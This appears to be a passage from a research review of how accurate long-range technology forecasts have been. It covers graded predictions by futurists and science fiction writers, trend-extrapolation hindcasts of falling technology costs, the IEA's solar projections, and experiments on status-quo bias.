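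Mullins in effect tested it by scoring longer-term forecasts on a wider range of subjects for Open Philanthropy, which picked 17 documents for their rigour and relevance. One turned out to contain no forecasts of its own. Her team extracted 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, but could establish what had happened for only 435. Of those, 152 (35%) were hits. The table shows the methods with more than ten forecasts.

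| Method | Hits | Documents | Average miss | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 (48%) | 3 | 5 years | +0.6 years |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 (41%) | 1 | 7 years | −0.4 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) | 5 | 5 years | −1.4 years |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) | 4 | 7 years | −0.8 years |
| Expert judgement | 10 of 61 (16%) | 1 | 10 years | −6.3 years |

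The gap between 48% for trend forecasts and 16% for expert forecasts is too large to be luck, but it is weak evidence that trends beat experts. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 panel. The three documents that used quantitative trends also had very different scores. A NASA study of space technology scored 68%, a United Nations study of city and country populations 43%, and a United Nations study of agriculture 20%, barely better than the panel. The subject or the authors' skill seems to have mattered about as much as the method. About 50 of the 80 trend forecasts came from the two United Nations studies, so most of the forecasts behind the 48% were about population and agriculture, not technology.

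The panel did badly even on whether events would happen. After Mullins removed 12 extreme errors from the data, only 19 of the panel's 58 remaining forecasts had come true, whether on time or not, compared with 52 of 78 from quantitative trends. Fye and colleagues found the opposite. The trend forecasts may have done better partly because a growing population will eventually pass almost any figure, while a new kind of machine may never arrive.

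The expert panel scored below Mullins's 21% baseline for random guessing, although she concluded that every method beat it. Her test checked whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being any better. The trends, models and scenarios did score far enough above 21% to make luck an unlikely explanation.

Longer forecasts did about as well as shorter ones in her data. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. But the margin for a hit widens with the length of the forecast, which makes guessing easier too. She estimates that a guess has a 12% chance of a hit at ten years and an average chance of about 31% at 21 to 36 years. The ten-year forecasts were therefore right almost three times as often as guesses would be, and the longest only slightly more often. On this reading, her results are consistent with Fye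 and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls with distance.

Mullins found a hit rate of 37% for long-term technology forecasts, still far above the other study's 14%. Two NASA documents may account for much of the difference. They contained 65 forecasts, of which 34 were hits. If all 65 concerned technology, the remaining technology forecasts had 13 hits in 63, or about 21%. NASA was largely forecasting its own field, in which it also decided what to build.

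Mullins's team rated how much interpretation each of these verdicts required, and only 22% required none. The data also don't show whether the 326 forecasts the team could not check were harder or easier to get right than the rest.

### Too early or too late

Forecasts with dates have not been consistently too early or too late, though some people claim that forecasters always expect too much too soon and others that they always underestimate change. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and Mullins found the same over longer periods. When the forecasts Mullins studied came true, they missed by about six years on average, but the average signed error was only about −1 year, meaning that events came slightly sooner than expected. Mistakes in both directions are ordinary, such as forecasts of mobile phones that were 13 years too late and of driverless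 cars that were three years too early.

But signed error leaves out events that have not happened, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical sample had a date to compare. If half of those 236 and all of the other 187 were too early, about 72% of the sample was too early.

That is probably too high, because not every failed forecast was early. A forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year until 2000 can be wrong without being early. Mullins also did not look for a date when a forecast had wrongly predicted that things would stay the same. Still, the even split holds only for forecasts that eventually came true.

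An average error can mislead because it leaves out forecasts that have not come true. The 1964 panel's 19 dated forecasts came true about six years sooner than it expected, which makes the panel look pessimistic. But its other 39 had still not come true when Mullins checked them more than 50 years later, which suggests the panel was far too optimistic about those. Some of its forecasts also seemed to describe things that already existed. For example, it expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers took such cases as a sign that they were misreading the forecast.

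Lists of forecasts also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, because there is no forecast to score. Kott and Perconti considered this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study, because they thought failing to foresee a technology was just as serious as predicting one that never appears.

According to *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, educated opinion usually underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists are often right about feasibility but expect it too soon. People who write down forecasts about a technology have usually decided that it is coming. Those who ignored or dismissed it seldom appear in the data, so we can learn little about them from an even split among the forecasters.

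### How someone who doubted everything would have done

Unlike collections of foolish quotations, these lists make it possible to estimate how well blanket scepticism would have worked. By the panel's ratings, a reader in 1967 who predicted that none of the 100 innovations in Kahn and Wiener's book would happen by 2000 would have been right in roughly 55 cases. The prediction would have been right for only about 20% of the innovations in computing and communications, but for at least half in every other field.

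Someone who rejected all of the positive military forecasts would have done much worse, though mainly because a single experimental system was enough to prove a rejection wrong. These figures cover only technologies that somebody thought worth predicting. Someone who doubted every idea that inventors were promoting at the time would probably have had a better record.

Someone who doubts only selected forecasts should do better than someone who doubts them all, but few studies have tested this. Kott and Perconti's review of earlier work includes one that did. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result is modest evidence of skill. The published summary does not give separate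 scores for the two kinds of prediction.

The military list also contains a few forecasts of what would not happen, all from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He expected no laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft and no battery-driven battlefield vehicles. He also thought networks would lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield. Two other authors expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, so the list could not have scored 100%. Kott and Perconti did not report a combined score for the negative forecasts.

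According to Luu, an engineer who has scored many people's predictions, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. He had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Luu points out that a sceptic who bets this way will not predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record is therefore good evidence that he can recognise exaggerated claims, but it gives little help in identifying the dramatic predictions that will come true.

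### Why one grader wrote "fine" and another wrote 7%

Committee reports tend to be cautious and to cover many subjects. People deciding whether to believe predictions of radical change are often more interested in individuals who made such predictions. Sceptics had used the supposedly dismal record of futurists to dismiss forecasts about advanced AI, so Karnofsky asked in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* how well these individuals had done.

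Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to examine forecasts by thoughtful people who were not famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century, who were famous for entertaining readers. Arb Research, a consultancy, then searched about a third of their nonfiction, in 475 files of essays, books and interviews.

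Arb marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. It also rated difficulty from 1 (already well known) to 5 (no trend to suggest it). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky then used the predictions made for 30 or more years ahead and left the ambiguous ones and near misses out of his percentages. The table shows how the result changes if those are counted differently.

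| Writer | Left out, as Karnofsky did | Half credit | Counted as wrong | Hard predictions only, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 34% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and described their combined record as "fine". He gave most weight to how surprising the correct predictions were. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. Leech, who worked on the scoring at Arb, recalled often smirking at a claim and then realising it had come true under a different name.

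The difficulty ratings are less reliable than the judgments of whether predictions came true. Asimov and Clarke appear to have done better on hard predictions than on easy ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Small samples could explain this, since only 21 of Asimov's hard predictions and 24 of Clarke's were clearly right or wrong. But the raters also knew what had happened, and the scale describes a 5 as "prescient", a word people use for predictions that came true. They may therefore have rated correct predictions as harder than equally bold ones that failed.

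Luu started from a different group, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and graded their predictions as written. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others' predictions too vague to score.

Luu's best-known result concerns Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technological progress to keep accelerating. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, claimed that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited, as it stood at the time, and found 4 correct out of the 59 he could rate, or 7%. Counting three more that he thought arguable would make it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

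Luu counted a prediction as wrong if any part of it was wrong. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but genetic algorithms were not, so Luu marked the prediction wrong. He also rejected a prediction of growing interest in neural networks and similar methods by 2009, noting that interest in neural networks surged in 2012. The part about neural networks would have counted as correct under Mullins's margin of three years for a ten-year forecast.

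Strict grading cannot explain the whole gap between 86% and 7%, though. Kurzweil also predicted that in 2019 computers would do most of the driving, household robots would be everywhere and reliable, and paper books would be almost completely obsolete. Those predictions were wrong even with any reasonable allowance for timing or wording.

Other people's grades for Kurzweil lie between the two. In two surveys that Stuart Armstrong organised on LessWrong, volunteers judged about as many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true as false, but for 2019 they judged almost three times as many false as true. Karnofsky used these surveys and concluded that Kurzweil's record was between "mediocre" and "fine", and that his predictions were too aggressive overall.

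Armstrong added up all the volunteers' grades, but the volunteers had skipped questions as they pleased. Luu objected that this gave more weight to the predictions that more people graded, and he preferred to average the grades for each prediction. On the predictions for 2019, averaging cut the share rated "true" from 12% to about 3% (3 out of 105) and the share rated "false" from 52% to about 30%, because averaging several people's grades pulls most results towards the middle. Luu's criticism of the total is sound, but the 3% is not a good estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy either.

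### One prediction under both sets of rules

In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. He added that, perhaps only 50 years later, a person would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London.

Arb marked this prediction correct. Karnofsky agreed, assuming that Clarke meant business calls and was not claiming that people would lose nothing by working remotely. When Karnofsky first drafted his article, the prediction also counted as hard. Arb later lowered its difficulty to 3, which means speculative but in line with existing trends. Karnofsky disagreed with the new rating, which removed a success from the list of hard predictions although the change reflected no new fact about the world.

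Luu did not grade this prediction, but his rules would treat it differently. Under them, one false part would make the whole prediction wrong. Mobile phones had made the first part true for most people by 2014. The second part is false if "just as well" has its usual meaning, since a banker in Bali still had to cope with the time difference and could not meet clients in person. The word "perhaps" might even disqualify the prediction, because Luu refused to score a prediction that something "may well" happen, and Mullins's rules exclude forecasts that depend on "perhaps".

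The forecast came true, but cables and ground-based masts carried most of the calls, rather than satellites. Luu says he gave futurists credit when they were right for the wrong reason, but that a stricter reader would not.

Scorers could therefore give the same sentence a full point, half a point or nothing, or leave it out of the total. The best choice depends on what the reader wanted to know in 1964. A telephone company planning decades ahead would have learned something valuable from Clarke, even though he exaggerated. A bank deciding whether it would still need a London office would have needed the second part to be right as written.

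Near misses explain little of the gap between the two graders' results. Counting every doubtful case as wrong lowers the three writers' scores by 3 to 9 percentage points, and Luu accepts that the writers would still be well ahead of his futurists. The graders differed more in whom they graded and what they counted as a prediction. Luu found that Arb had marked a series of questions about computers in sport as "unambiguously right", although no outcome could have made them wrong. Luu also would not score predictions that an existing trend would become somewhat bigger.

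Even counting the predictions in a text is hard. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's in a typical run, seven received the same score, and the models were generally harsher. The test was small, but a success rate is not very precise if both the number of correct predictions and the total number depend on who is reading.

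Defenders of futurists reply that strict grading penalizes bold forecasters. Someone who makes many radical predictions that each come true ten years late has understood something important but scores zero. Luu accepts the principle but denies that it helps Kurzweil, because his correct predictions were mostly tame, such as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading.

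*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a LessWrong reply, objects that Luu evaluates track records very differently from how its author would. Karnofsky had already said that others might reasonably read the same predictions differently, and he linked to the full list so that they could. He also separates overconfidence from inaccuracy, which a single percentage combines. He argues that past futurists were overconfident, but that this doesn't mean they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Kahn and Wiener fit this description, since 45% of their predictions were correct and their stated confidence was about twice that.

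Luu replies that a success rate for vague predictions, such as Asimov's 44%, gives no reason to expect the same rate from forecasts that name a year and a measurable result. He also thinks that better technique helps only people who understand the subject. His examples of good forecasters knew their industry in detail. One is the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions from 2004 right. Luu picked these examples from memory because he already thought the forecasters had done well, so they are weaker evidence than the futurists he assessed. Knowledge was not always enough. In the 1990s Microsoft's leaders foresaw the importance of the web browser, but Steve Ballmer, who ran the company when the iPhone appeared, said there was "no chance" that the phone would win a significant share of the market.

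## Testing trend extrapolation on historical data

A trend forecast is a number, such as the price of a solar panel in 2030, so scoring it takes much less judgement than scoring the verbal forecasts of Clarke or Kurzweil. Forecasts from quantitative trends also had the highest hit rate in Mullins's collection, though they came from only three documents. Researchers can test a trend rule without published forecasts by applying it to old data and seeing how it would have done, a method called hindcasting.

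The researcher hides the later part of a series of yearly prices, fits the rule to the earlier part and uses it to forecast the hidden prices. The error is the gap between the forecast and actual prices. The researcher then moves the cut-off by a year and repeats the test. In an example from the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014. Their forecast ranges covered all the hidden data up to 2018, although four years is a short test.

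### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ × (1 − r)ᵗ

Here C₀ is the cost at the start, r is the yearly fall and t is the number of years. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, links cost to experience instead of time. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

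C(x) = C₁ × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is about 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. After five doublings, cumulative output is 32 times what it was and the cost is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of what it was. Each further 20% cut takes more production than the last because cumulative output has to double again.

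People usually explain Wright's law by saying that manufacturers learn by making things, whereas Moore's law implies that costs fall at the same rate whatever anyone does. The two rules are hard to tell apart in practice. If cumulative output doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 7% a year, so both rules give the same forecast. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of cumulative output changes. If it began to double every six years instead, Wright's law would give a fall of less than 4% a year, while Moore's would still give 7%.

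### How large the errors were

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and output. One rule, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. A rule with more adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in the old data, and hindcasting is designed to expose this problem.

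Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The test favored Wright's law by giving it the cumulative output, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one rule forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too, so a forecaster would gain little by averaging them.

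Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. They treated the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A shock has a lasting effect because the next year's change starts from the new cost, not from the old trend line. The forecaster estimates the drift from past data and extends it from the latest cost. If the shocks are independent, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is:

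K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term under the root, τ, comes from future shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift and shrinks as the record gets longer. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be too high or too low if K were 0.1, meaning shocks of about 10% a year.

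| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 20 past changes | Unlimited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 | 1.56 |

More data hardly improves a forecast one year ahead but helps a lot with one 20 years ahead. Even with an unlimited record, forecasts would still have substantial errors.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five past changes and made up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with distance at about the expected rate, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which the simple formula ignores. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value to match the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. Still, a single parameter could not have made the formula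 fit at nearly all of the 20 distances if errors had grown very differently. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

They then applied the adjusted model to solar panels, which had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980 and cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. From their figures, the central forecast for 2030 works out to about 15 cents, with a 95% range of about 2 cents to nearly $1.20. Although that range is very wide for a technology with 33 years of data, the forecast gave only about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, so anyone who expected prices to stay the same would have needed a strong reason.

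### Trends against experts and energy models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from trend rules with forecasts from experts. Researchers had earlier asked experts to predict the costs of six energy technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues made trend forecasts for the same technologies from the data available in various past years, then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The trend forecasts' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies.

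Both methods were too pessimistic, however, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues thought that government policies and market changes had probably sped up progress across the energy sector. If so, most of the errors could have had a common cause, and the six results would be weaker evidence than six independent ones. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that trend rules beat experts in general. The forecasts also extended no more than ten years ahead.

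*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The hindcasts used a version of Wright's law with error ranges, and took actual later production as an input. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, as expected from a short and erratic record. Farmer worked on this study and the two that developed the method, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

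Way and colleagues also looked at the large models that economists use to compare climate policies. Nine modelling teams had made 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 under the average projection and at least $54 under any of them, but it cost about $20. Extrapolating solar power's long-run fall of about 10% a year would have given $35, which is also too high but much closer.

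Modellers probably erred partly because they had added limits to the trend. Many used Wright's law but set a "floor", a cost below which solar power could never fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Many also capped how fast the world could build solar plants. Some such limits must exist, since a panel cannot cost nothing to make, but the modellers had no good evidence of where they were, and their guesses all pushed projected costs upward.

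Researchers running a hindcast already know the outcome when they choose the rule, so a forecast published in advance is better evidence. Way and colleagues cite one from 2010 that used Wright's law to predict the cost of solar power in 2020. It was far more accurate than any projection the energy modellers made at the time.

Experts also sometimes expect too much progress. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The price of nuclear electricity had been rising, so extending that trend would have corrected the forecasts upwards, just as extending the trend for solar power would have corrected solar forecasts downwards.

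### How much solar power the world would build

Official projections of solar construction were too low for even longer. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes long-range scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these scenarios with actual installations. In edition after edition, the IEA's main scenario had yearly additions of solar capacity staying roughly flat. Additions then grew, and the IEA again projected flat additions from the new, higher level. The 2018 scenario even had yearly additions declining until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

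The IEA's ambitious scenarios were also too low for solar power. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer wrote in pv magazine that the 2022 edition's scenario for ending net carbon emissions by 2050 had solar additions peaking at 657 gigawatts (GW) a year in 2040. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports the IEA's count for 2025. PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025* reports a count of 664 GW by the trade body SolarPower Europe, and by that count the world passed the 2040 peak 15 years early. Lopez and his colleagues reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 and found that the IEA had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but underestimated solar power throughout. They advocate a fully renewable energy system and expect about four times as much solar capacity in 2050 as the IEA's scenario, but the installation figures come from the IEA and SolarPower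 Europe.

The IEA replies that these were never forecasts. Its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that each scenario shows what would follow from particular assumptions about policy. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* quotes a similar answer that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, gave critics in 2015. He said the agency's projections for hydropower and wind had been "on the dot", and its solar scenarios reflected the support governments were giving at the time.

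This is a fair defence of any single edition. If a scenario assumes no new subsidies and governments then introduce some, the extra construction does not show that the scenario was wrong. The defence is weaker for the whole series, because governments kept adding support and grid planners needed to know what was likely to happen. It also does not explain the errors in projected costs. Way and colleagues found that the IEA's projected solar costs were too high even in its scenarios with the strongest climate policies. The Energy Watch Group, a campaigning research network, complained in 2015 that the costs the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040 had already been reached, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015).

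The IEA also publishes real forecasts of renewable energy for the next few years, and has had to raise them sharply too. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* that the 2022 forecast had 76% more growth than the one from two years earlier. Some of that increase reflected new policies after Russia invaded Ukraine. But commercial forecasters, who had no reason to assume fixed policies, made similar errors. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations through 2024 to peak at 120 to 125 GW. They reached about 135 GW in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

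In its Current Policies Scenario, which it brought back in 2025, the IEA assumes that inadequate infrastructure, the cost of connecting solar power to grids, and shortages of finance will slow solar adoption below its recent pace. These obstacles are real, but assuming them does not show how much they will slow construction.

Extending the trend in solar construction would have led to the opposite error, overestimating growth. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its use kept growing at the historical rate. In 2025 it supplied just over 8% of electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. Solar output had grown by an average of 44% a year for three decades, according to Way and colleagues, but it grew by only about 27% in 2025. Farmer and Lafond had warned that output was more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend.

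They contrasted their extrapolation with an IEA scenario, optimistic by the agency's standards, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. If annual solar output keeps rising by the same amount each year as it did in 2025 and electricity demand grows by 3% a year, solar power will pass 16% in the early 2030s. The extrapolation was therefore much too early, and the scenario will probably be almost 20 years too late.

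The IEA's latest forecast again shows annual solar additions staying roughly flat. The agency expects the world to add almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, more than three-quarters of it solar, according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026). That is a little over 600 GW of solar a year, about the same as in 2025. This time there is a specific reason to expect a pause. In mid-2025 China, which builds more than half of the world's new solar capacity, replaced fixed prices for solar electricity with competitive auctions. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change and then slowed down, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). SolarPower Europe expects worldwide solar additions to fall in 2026.

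### Which technologies have a trend to extend

Long series of prices exist mainly for things that people kept making. Nagy and colleagues required ten years of data, so Bersey's electric cabs, which ran for two, could not have qualified. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They judged this from the whole of each series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that became cheaper for six years and then more expensive could therefore be excluded, along with some of the worst forecasting errors. They got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the remaining 53, but that check cannot detect a bias in how they chose the 53.

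About 80% of those 66 technologies were getting cheaper. Way and colleagues, by contrast, write that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, and capturing carbon dioxide from industrial plants has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The hindcasts therefore show that a technology that has improved steadily will probably continue to improve, but they give little evidence of how likely a new one is to start improving.

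A technology with no cost record has no trend to extrapolate, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgement. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a compromise in which researchers ask experts how complex the design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than what the technology will cost. They then use the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. When other researchers tested this on three technologies with known histories, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The method still needs an estimate of how many units people will build.

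Trends also break. Coal power plants became cheaper to build for decades until about 1980, and then more expensive. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that around 2010, the cost of reaching orbit began to fall faster with each doubling of cumulative payload. A forecaster with data up to 2009 would have missed the change. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges include the effect of such breaks in their sample, so they give some idea of how much breaks add to forecast errors on average, but they cannot show when the next break will happen.

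Even a perfect forecast of solar panel prices would not predict how people use the panels. A panel's price excludes installation and the batteries needed to supply electricity at night, and storage matters more as solar power's share grows. Where the grid often fails, households and small businesses are buying rooftop panels to get a better supply. The IEA finds that small installations like these have improved electricity service for about 70 million households. A planner who considered only whether solar power could replace a reliable grid might not have expected this demand where storage was expensive.

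## Experiments on how people judge the new against the familiar

People often use "status-quo bias" to describe errors like the IEA's flat projections of solar construction, but the term covers three different things: preferring an option because it is the current one, thinking something is good because it exists or is old, and expecting the present to continue. Only the last is a forecast, so a mapmaker who loves paper maps can still correctly predict that drivers will stop buying them.

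A preference for existing technology can still distort a forecast, because someone who is content with it may look harder for faults in its rival. That preference also affects what customers and governments do, which a forecaster has to predict. If customers keep using what they have, a forecast of slow change may be right even though the new technology is better.

### Preferring the current option

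Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked how to invest an inheritance and gave two to four options. Each student saw only one version of the question. In some versions the inheritance was cash, while in others much of it was already in one of the investments and students were told that the cost of switching was insignificant.

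Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared the popularity of 66 options across six such questions. In 46 cases, the option was most popular when it was the current one, less popular when no option was current, and least popular when a different one was. If a share N of students chose an option in the neutral version, the share who chose it as the current option was roughly:

0.17 + 0.83N

An option that would get half the votes in a neutral choice therefore gets about 59% when it is the current option, and one that would get 10% gets about 25%. Being the current option could decide a close contest but could not win a majority for an option few people liked. The choices were hypothetical, and the students earned nothing for choosing well.

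In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and local farmers. They were told that an earlier official had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. On average, they gave it 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively. Forecasters who start from today's figure and adjust it too little would make a similar mistake, although these students were choosing an amount rather than predicting one.

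Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of Americans recruited online (311 and 316 people). The original study had used small groups, and Xiao and colleagues estimated that its tests had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They found the bias again in questions about a safety budget, investments and a choice of jobs, but little sign of it in a question about the colour of a new car.

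The exception may show why people prefer the current option. Changing the colour of a car on order costs almost nothing, and the buyer knows what the new colour will be. Changing jobs means moving house and working with strangers, even if the question doesn't mention it. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be reasonable caution about costs and risks, but costs cannot easily explain the result for investments, where the question ruled them out.

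In a 1991 survey that Xiao and colleagues review, Hartman and colleagues asked roughly 1,500 American electricity customers to choose between combinations of reliability and price. Around 60% of households preferred the service they already had, however reliable it was. Some had probably adapted to their supply, for instance by buying candles or a generator. Still, if people with frequent power cuts and people with few both prefer what they have, their satisfaction is poor evidence of how much reliability a new technology would need.

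### Thinking things good because they exist

The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall studied whether people think something is good simply because it exists. *Status Quo Institution Bias*, a blog post, quotes their summary of four studies. People rated an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative, and found a shape more attractive when they heard that it was common. In another study, imagining an event made people think it was more likely, and the more likely they thought it was, the more favourably they rated it. This shows that expecting something can make people like it. The study did not test whether liking something also makes people expect it, in which case the two could reinforce each other.

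Newswise's *Longer is better* describes five studies the same psychologists then ran on how something's age affects people's opinion of it. Participants compared two requirements for a university degree, one presented as the existing rule and the other as a possible replacement. The longer a requirement had supposedly been in force, the better they rated it. Acupuncture also got higher ratings when people read that doctors had practised it for longer. These higher ratings are not necessarily a mistake, since doctors might have abandoned a useless treatment.

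The other three studies tried to remove such good reasons. People rated a painting and an oak tree as more attractive when they thought them older, and preferred the taste of a chocolate that had supposedly been on sale for longer. When the researchers asked why, people mentioned taste, texture and smell, but nobody mentioned how long the chocolate had been on sale. People may therefore not notice when age affects their judgement.

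Age is better evidence of quality for a technology than for chocolate, because engineers have had time to find the rare faults in an old machine. A new one can have faults that nobody has seen yet, as driverless cars did. But an old technology's age doesn't show how fast its newer rival is improving. A forecaster who treats age as general proof of quality will overestimate how good the rival must become before people switch.

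*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports two studies in which people who resist change rated common or long-established things more highly, while people who accept change rated them lower. Most early buyers of a technology, and most people who write forecasts about it, may well be in the second group. If so, experiments on the general public could give the wrong idea of which way forecasters err.

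### Underestimating growth

People who expect the present to continue may expect no change, or they may expect change but underestimate its pace. William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated the second error in 1975. In one of their problems, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1970 to 1974, and people had to estimate intuitively its value in 1979. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

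In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model of this error, people shown a series that grows by a factor of e^b at each step extend it as if the factor were αe^(βb). According to a later study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, α was about 1 and β was typically below 0.2. The pollution index has a b of 1, so with α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would expect it to grow by 22% a year instead of 172%, and would predict about 400 for 1979. The later study's title indicates that showing people more of the series did not help.

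*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people misjudged exponential series considerably less when the numbers fell than when they rose. With falling series, about a quarter of the people who worked from numbers gave statistically correct answers. People may therefore project the falling cost of computing more accurately than the rising amount of computing a dollar buys, although both describe the same progress.

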